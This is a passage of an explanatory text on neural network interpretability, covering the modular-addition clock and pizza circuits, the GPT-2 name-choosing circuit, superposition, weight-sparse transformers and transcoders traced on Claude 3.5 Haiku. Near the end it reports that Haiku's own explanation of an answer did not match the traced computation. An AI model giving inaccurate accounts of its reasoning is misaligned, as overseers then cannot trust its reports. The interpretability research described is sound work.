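The Aug-Tree method builds a decision tree, using a language model to suggest related phrases for each test. The finished tree only checks for the phrases on its lists, so a person can read and apply it without the language model. Aug-Linear also uses a language model, to improve a weighted sum. These models are often more accurate than ordinary trees and weighted sums, and they still show the whole calculation.

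TreePrompt instead builds a tree out of instructions in ordinary language, such as a question about whether the reviewer liked the acting. A language model answers the questions for every new text. People can follow the path through the tree, but they can't see how the model arrived at each answer, much as Shapiro's chess trees did not show the code behind their variables.

If the finished model runs without the language model that helped write it, readers don't need to understand the language model. They can inspect every test in the finished model and measure that model's accuracy on new cases, as they would with rules from a human expert. Unlike CORELS, a language model doesn't prove that no better set of rules exists.

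## A small neural network that does modular addition

The researchers in Pittsburgh could not check what their pneumonia network had learned. Researchers have since worked out almost the entire computation in a few small networks. The best-known example does modular addition, which starts again from zero when the sum reaches a fixed number. On a clock, 10 + 3 is 1, because 13 is one more than 12. Similarly, 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2.

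In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with about 227,000 parameters to add modulo 113. It has a single layer with 512 neurons and four attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention step. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. The network converts each number into a list of 128 values. At the end, it scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

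There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. The network had roughly 59 parameters for every training pair, more than enough to memorize the answers, and at first it did. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The network could not have reached that accuracy by memorizing the training answers, so it must have learned a method.

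### Addition on circles

The method places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, each number is k places further around than the one before it, so the number a sits at an angle of wa, where w = 2πk/p and p is 113. The network uses several frequencies at once and does the following for each:

1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), its coordinates on the circle, and do the same for b.
2. Find the coordinates of a + b with two standard identities:
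   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).

The network then adds up each candidate's scores from all the frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and the correct answer reaches this maximum at every frequency. The network doesn't have to subtract 113 when the inputs add up to 113 or more, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

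For 3 + 4 modulo 5 at frequency 1, each step is 72°. The number 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The identities give

cos = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809
sin = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the coordinates of 144°, the position of 2. At frequency 2 each step is 144°, and the same calculation gives a second set of scores:

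| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the correct answer and its closest rivals. This matters more with 113 candidates, because wrong answers near the correct one also score highly on a single circle, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At frequency 35, it scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the correct answer scores 5.

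The identities in step 2 require multiplication, but most of a transformer's operations only add up weighted inputs. Attention can multiply because its weights depend on the input. Two of the four heads do this, each at one frequency, while the other two mainly strengthen the signals for all five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with waves of a single frequency accounts for over 85 percent of the variation in the neuron's output. Frequency 14, for example, has 44 neurons. Much of the network is therefore decomposable in Lipton's sense, but only to a reader who knows trigonometry.

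### What happened when researchers removed frequencies

A pattern in the parameters could be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network to test their explanation. They measured the loss, an error score that falls as the network gives more probability to the correct answers. Giving all 113 possible answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
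|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with the formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the five frequencies from the neurons' combined output | 5.27 |

When the five frequencies were removed from its scores, the network did worse than guessing. Keeping only those five made it do slightly better than before, so the rest of the scores was mostly noise. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any other single frequency did no harm. Four more networks, trained from different random parameters, each used three or four frequencies. The frequencies varied between networks, but removing them had similar effects.

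The explanation also accounted for grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's accuracy at earlier stages of training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. The network memorized answers for the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually built the circular method until about pass 9,400, while its accuracy on new pairs remained low. After that it lost the memorized answers, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters during training. The circular method works with smaller parameters than memorization does, so weight decay favors it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism as it forms.

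Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. But the sum of five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the scores, and 79 neurons did not fit the formulas well. They showed what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other.

### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks can reach the same answers in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention. In others, the researchers fixed the attention weights so that they didn't depend on the input, which prevented attention from multiplying inputs together. Both kinds reached 100 percent accuracy. The researchers called the method that Nanda's group had described the "clock" and the method used by the networks with fixed attention the "pizza".

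The pizza method averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle. In the example with 5 numbers, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies in the direction of 252°. The other two pairs with the answer 2 are 0 with 2 and 1 with itself. Their midpoints lie in the opposite direction, at 72°, so all three midpoints are on one line through the center. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify the line. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values.

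The method has a weakness. If two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the center, where all the lines meet. The score for each candidate is therefore

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

and the first factor is close to zero for such pairs. When the researchers left a pizza network only one of its circles, its accuracy was 32.8 percent. With three circles it was 91.4 percent. The network also had three weaker circles on which the formerly opposite numbers were close together, and with all six it was always right.

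The pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in this network's scores on a single circle, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. Networks switched from pizza to clock as Zhong and colleagues made attention more variable, and wider networks needed more variable attention to switch. A third group of networks fitted neither description. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34 percent of the fully accurate one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these patterns.

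### Whether the clock exists

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. A prime such as 59 has no factors like 7 and 13 to divide by, so the networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together on its circle and include the correct one. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets, and only the correct answer is in all of them.

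This description fits networks with one to four layers, but it is more abstract than the earlier ones and doesn't specify how a particular network computes each set. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also examined how individual networks do this, and analyzed two of the networks that Zhong's group had published. In the supposed clock network, the signals entering the neurons formed the same disc of midpoints as in the pizza network. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

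Measurements in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggest how a network that uses the pizza method could be mistaken for one that uses the clock method. In their pizza network, the clock formula accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the complete scores, while the pizza formula accounted for 86 percent. Each neuron mainly carried one frequency but also a weaker wave at twice that frequency. The weaker waves raised the correct answer's score when the two numbers were on opposite sides of the circle, which hid the pizza method's weakness. A network's scores are therefore not enough to tell the two methods apart.

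Yip and colleagues also explained the step that earlier work had left open, at least for pizza networks. Each neuron contributes something like a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the area under it, which is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)). All these accounts share the circles, the frequencies and the final formula, but they differ on how the network gets from the positions of two numbers to the position of their sum.

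### Rival explanations of networks that combine rearrangements

A similar disagreement arose over networks trained on other mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as one operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by another in the set. Rotations of a clock hand form a group, and combining them is modular addition. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group. Researchers trained networks to take two rearrangements and identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in order.

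*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the circular method to such groups. In this account, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, then multiplies the two matrices and compares the result with each candidate answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposed a different account, based on the finding that many neurons gave nearly the same output for every member of certain sets, called cosets. One coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the second object to the fourth place. In this view, the network finds the answer by combining many facts about which cosets the rearrangements belong to.

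Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups of researchers had described real properties of individual neurons, which appeared in every network Wu and colleagues examined. But the first account did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices, and the second allowed many choices of parameters that would give wrong answers. In Wu and colleagues' account, the network learns a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced ones, and each matrix moves these points onto one another. Neurons compare the points in pairs, so 5 points need at least 25 neurons and 10 points need at least 100. This explains why networks learned one kind of matrix, which needs 5 points, much more often than another kind of the same size, which needs 10.

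The researchers who proposed the coset account tested it by altering parts of their networks, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that they knew could not work that way, and the results still seemed to support the coset account. Such experiments can refute an explanation, but passing them may be weak evidence for it. Nanda and colleagues used a more demanding test. They replaced parts of the network with exact formulas, and the network still worked.

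### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test of an explanation. Running a small network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but this proof is long and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the inputs and still guarantee a certain accuracy. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or one that guarantees higher accuracy.

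They tried this on a simpler task than modular addition, which was to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 transformers that had attention but no neurons, with about 8,300 parameters each. The explanation is that the network pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that used different amounts of this explanation. Three of them show the trade-off, with averages over all the networks:

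| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, to cover the input 50, 12, 7, 31, it checks inputs made up of 50, 31 and 12, and inputs made up of 50, 31 and 7. If the network is right on all of them, its structure guarantees that it is also right on 50, 12, 7, 31. This takes about four million times less work than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

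The third proof also treats groups of small numbers together and replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations. The real network differs slightly from these approximations, and the guarantee must hold even if every difference does as much damage as possible. The guarantee therefore drops to 70 percent, although the networks are as accurate as before. A version of this proof that did not use the fact that some parts of the calculation barely vary took about as many operations but guaranteed only 34.9 percent.

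These worst-case assumptions compound quickly. In the calculation that sets the attention weights, one simple pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in that calculation separately, the possible errors multiplied until the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The errors mostly don't combine so badly in the real network, but the researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why. They consider this a major obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

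Wu and colleagues used the same approach to compare the explanations of the rearrangement networks. Running every input took 2.2 seconds on average, while a proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. This proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks but 0 percent for about half. They inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did deviate from the explanation. Their best proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0 percent for every network. The account still describes real properties of the neurons, and a different translation into a proof might have done better.

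For modular addition, Yip and colleagues proved that the errors in their rectangle approximation were at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency, but the actual errors were 3 to 5 percent. So even for one of the most thoroughly studied networks, researchers can derive much less of its accuracy from their explanation than they can observe.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Later research has focused on why training produces these circles. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) shows that, in a simplified version of the task, a network learns frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest in the data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains that two training runs end up with different frequencies because the random starting parameters determine which frequency comes to dominate in each neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that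 if a network's parameters follow suitable waves, its chance of giving the correct sum approaches 100% as the number of neurons grows.

Networks other than transformers can learn this method too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator on pictures that stood for numbers. Given pictures of a and b, the generator had to draw the picture for their sum, and it computed the same products of sines and cosines. *Alternating Gradient Flows* notes that researchers have found similar waves in large language models that do arithmetic, although addition is a tiny part of what those models do.

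Compact proofs have spread more slowly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for scoring the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) adapts them to crosscoders, which describe several layers of a network with one shared set of features. These proofs give an upper limit on how far the description can be from the network's actual values in the last layer. They leave out the step that computes the features, because including it would make the proofs too long.

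### Why 227,000 parameters fit on one page

The addition network has almost 400 times as many parameters as the pneumonia network, but its parameters repeat a few patterns. Someone who understands how the 44 neurons for frequency 14 work together knows roughly how the neurons for the other four frequencies work too. A larger modulus would hardly lengthen the explanation. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a network that adds modulo 10,000 needs roughly twice as many frequencies as one that adds modulo 100.

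This is possible because modular addition has a short description. The risk of dying from pneumonia depends on dozens of facts about a patient, and there may be no brief formula for it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since researchers in the 1990s lacked today's methods for studying networks. But it shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to the length of the best explanation.

The modular addition network gives some idea of how much work it takes to find an explanation of a neural network. Participants in Piltaver and colleagues' study could use a small decision tree within seconds. Nanda and colleagues report "significant amounts of manual effort" for one network, and specialists still disagreed about part of the method almost three years later. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* describes the first step as staring at the parameters and the neurons' outputs, and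 says that even a one-layer network is too large to display all at once.

The specialists also knew the correct answer for every input and the mathematics behind it, so they could recognize sines and cosines as a sensible way to add. Doctors, judges and anyone else who studies a network that predicts deaths or crimes have no such formula to look for.

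## GPT-2 small and networks trained to be readable

Language has no formula like the one for modular addition, so researchers who study language models often pick one narrow behavior with a definable right answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, about 550 times as many as the addition network, and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

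GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the other name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences. The researchers' main measure was the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

### Swapping values between two runs

A program can display which words an attention head draws on, but this doesn't reveal whether the head affects the answer. Activation patching tests that by moving internal values from one run of the model to another:

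1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi. No name appears twice, so nothing marks one of them as the answer.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with its output from the second run.
4. Compare the logit differences. If the difference falls sharply, the head was carrying information that the answer depends on.

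Wang and colleagues used a more precise version called path patching, which swaps a head's output only where it feeds into a chosen later part of the network. Working backwards, they first found the heads that directly change the final scores, then the heads that influence those, and continued until they reached the names in the sentence.

### Seven groups of attention heads

The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. The table lists them roughly in the order the network uses them. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

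| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went", the word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this word |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to "went", which also reveals that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | The final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
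| Name mover heads (3) | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | The final "to" | Copy the name if the regular name movers stop working |

The circuit finds the name that appears twice, steers attention away from it and copies the other one. In further swaps, changing the position information from the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the logit difference almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had little effect. So these heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared rather than which name it was.

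When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads unexpectedly took over. Seeing little change after removing a part therefore doesn't prove that the part was unused. They suspect that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

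The purpose of the negative name movers was also unclear. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty for its mistakes. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), later work by McDougall and colleagues identified one of the two as a copy-suppression head, which discourages the model from repeating earlier words.

### How much of the behavior the circuit recovers

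To test the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues switched off every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over the sentences with three names. The circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

This figure leaves out a lot. The researchers studied only attention heads and let the blocks of ordinary neurons run as usual. The model could not do the task without the neuron blocks after the first layer, but the researchers did not explain what those blocks contribute. The averages also preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" but not why it predicts a name.

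A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, scored about the same, so a high score also did not identify this circuit uniquely. In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. When they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, the gap between the two logit differences reached 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The full model must have been using parts that the circuit lacked.

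*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the 87 percent score depends heavily on how researchers remove parts of the model. Wang and colleagues had described specific connections between heads but tested the circuit by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit's output favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model's did. Other reasonable choices lowered the score. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

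### Sentences that repeat both names

An explanation should also predict what a model does with new inputs. Because the circuit relies on repetition, Wang and colleagues expected that repeating "Mary" as well would cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent before. Adding a sentence about John did not raise the error rate.

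But the model should arguably have done even worse, since no unrepeated name was left to copy. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested similar sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. On average, GPT-2 small still favored "Mary" by about 8 to 1. The circuit favored "Mary" even more strongly. Its logit difference was 129 percent of the full model's, or 259 percent when a further sentence mentioned her a third time.

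Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. With everything outside the circuit switched off, only the second "John" could activate the duplicate token heads, so the circuit always rejected "John" even though both names appeared twice. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads split its attention between the two repeated names. When the researchers searched for new circuits for these sentences, they found all the same heads, with some added connections. Wang and colleagues had identified parts that the model reuses, but their account of finding the repeated name and copying the other one does not fully describe what those parts do.

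The explanation may not carry over to other networks either. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) swapped the outputs of groups of heads at the last word between sentences with different answers. They looked for the smallest group that made the model switch to the other sentence's answer more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models of the same design, trained from different random starting parameters, needed two. Among ten training runs of another language model, one needed a single head and another needed five, although both were at least 97 percent accurate.

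Years of work have therefore gone into explaining how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates. The circuit does not explain how the model can continue text on almost any subject. Even the parts of the explanation are large, since each attention head contains nearly 200,000 parameters, almost as many as the entire addition network.

### Why ordinary networks seemed hard to read

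Explaining a network neuron by neuron would give more detail, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. If a neuron responded to both cats and cars, for example, a reader could not tell from its activity which of the two was present.

The superposition hypothesis offers a reason. A network may benefit from keeping track of far more features than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to draw. One of them received five numbers, each standing for a feature, and had to compress them into two numbers and then reconstruct the original five. Most of the time a feature was absent and its number was zero. Otherwise, the number was between 0 and 1. Some features were more important than others, so getting them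 wrong cost more. The formulas are

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of five features, h is the pair of stored numbers and x′ is the reconstruction. The table of weights W gives each feature a direction on a flat surface. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the point h lies in that feature's direction and adds a constant from b. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, as in the lending network.

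When all five features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The drawback is interference, because reading one feature also picks up traces of others. Suppose the five directions are 72° apart and have a length of 1, and the network subtracts 0.31 from each reading. The table shows what happens when feature 1 is present alone, and when features 1 and 3 are both present, always with a value of 1:

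| Feature | Direction | 1 alone: raw reading | 1 alone: final | 1 and 3: raw reading | 1 and 3: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative numbers with zero removes all the interference. Feature 1 comes out somewhat too low, which the network could correct by making the directions longer. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the reconstruction misses both and contains feature 2, which was not in the input.

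Such mistakes matter little if features are rare. If each feature is present 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 8 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent if each is present half the time. Elhage and colleagues argue that many features of real data are rare. For instance, most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King.

The example also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. The first stored number changes with all five features, so a neuron that carried it would seem to respond to a random mixture of them. Larger networks could store many more features in this way, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

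Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen, but cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Some researchers now doubt that neurons are such a poor starting point. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that neurons can give explanations as compact as those from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating overlapping features.

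### Training a network with few connections

If features overlap because every neuron can connect to everything, one solution is to remove most of the connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training transformers similar in design to GPT-2 to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and gradually lowered the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

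A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network. The researchers also allowed only about one in four neurons to be active at once.

They then tested the models on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. For each task, a second program pruned the model, searching for the smallest set of nodes, such as single neurons, that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on those nodes.

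### A complete circuit for closing quotation marks

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
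2. A later attention head multiplies a number from the last token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key. It attends most to the token with the largest product. The query is practically constant and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from the opening mark to the last token. A positive signal raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative signal raises the score of a single one.

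Unlike the explanation of the circuit in GPT-2 small, this one goes down to individual weights. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. With so few connections to check, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit even without knowing the task in advance. They spent about one working day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

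The circuit for counting brackets is less tidy, but it led to a successful prediction. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did close long lists with too few brackets, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

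### The cost of removing connections

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. This is partly because today's chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and gain little when most of those numbers are zeros in scattered places. Gao and colleagues conclude that training the most advanced models this way will not be feasible.

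For a network of a given total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, because the same connections were spread over more neurons. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Qwen3.8-27B has hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes keeping larger models readable as a challenge.

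Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one to learn about dense models without replacing them. They connected the two with "bridges" that translate the internal values of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single and translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, but suggest that a sparse model could help explain a dense one on a narrow, important subject such as deception.

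### Readable circuits that may be wrong

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. But the pruning program could produce circuits for things the model did not do.

One task was to continue a sentence about a boy with "he" and a sentence about a girl with "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense, "is" for a boy's name and "when" for a girl's. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95 percent accurate, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. Removing the right combination of nodes can apparently create a new behavior instead of isolating an existing one.

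Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model can't have relied on this shortcut, because it was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender. Yet pruning often found a circuit that used the shortcut and failed on those sentences. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies here, since the circuit gave the right outputs on the pruning sentences but used a different method from the full model.

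Drori's results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may be more faithful. But when Drori used averages, the circuits for the simple choice between "he" and "she" had about 100 nodes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined one weight at a time, without pruning. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered near words about speech such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else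 undid at most 25 percent. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the text.

In two sparse models, 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training helped, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description. The rules that passed explain only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

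### Sparse networks and small trees

Forcing weights to zero resembles limiting the depth of a decision tree or penalizing each rule in CORELS. In each case, people limit the model's complexity before training and may have to accept less accurate predictions. Jo and colleagues' small trees lost accuracy this way, but the three rules for the Florida records did not. Predicting code or ordinary text depends on far more patterns, so the same kind of restriction reduces accuracy much more.

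The restriction also leaves a network harder to read than a small tree. A person can read all of a tree with seven nodes, but Drori's smallest sparse network still had about half a million nonzero weights, and a reader needed a pruning program to find the few that seemed relevant to one task. However, Gao and colleagues' networks became easier to read when they gained neurons but no additional connections, whereas a tree becomes harder to read whenever it grows.

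## Claude 3.5 Haiku: traced computation and the model's own explanations

Training a commercial language model with as few connections as Gao and colleagues' networks would cost too much. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic therefore built a more readable approximation of a model already in use, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic released this small commercial model in October 2024 without giving its number of parameters. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to trace how Haiku produced particular answers.

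Unlike a rule list or tree, Haiku can answer questions about itself in ordinary language. One of its answers did not match the researchers' trace of the computation.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to separate the overlapping features in a language model. It converts the list of numbers at one point in the model into a much longer list of features, then approximately rebuilds the original numbers from those features. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero, so only a few features represent each input.

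In Elhage and colleagues' toy network, a perfect autoencoder would recover whichever of the five features were present from the two stored numbers. Nobody knows a language model's features in advance, so researchers infer what each one represents from the texts that activate it most.

An autoencoder lists the features at one point in a model, but it doesn't show how the next block of neurons turns them into other features. A transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, also using a long list of features that are mostly zero. Researchers can use these features in place of the neurons and calculate how strongly one feature influences another.

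Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the model's values in one layer and can contribute to the output of the neuron block in that layer and every later one. For layer n, the formulas are

a(n) = JumpReLU(E(n) × x(n))
ŷ(n) = D(1, n) × a(1) + D(2, n) × a(2) + ... + D(n, n) × a(n)

Here x(n) is the list of values that the layer's features read, a(n) is the list of features, and ŷ(n) is the predicted output of the neuron block. E and D are tables of weights. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so activating one more feature usually adds more to the penalty than strengthening one already active.

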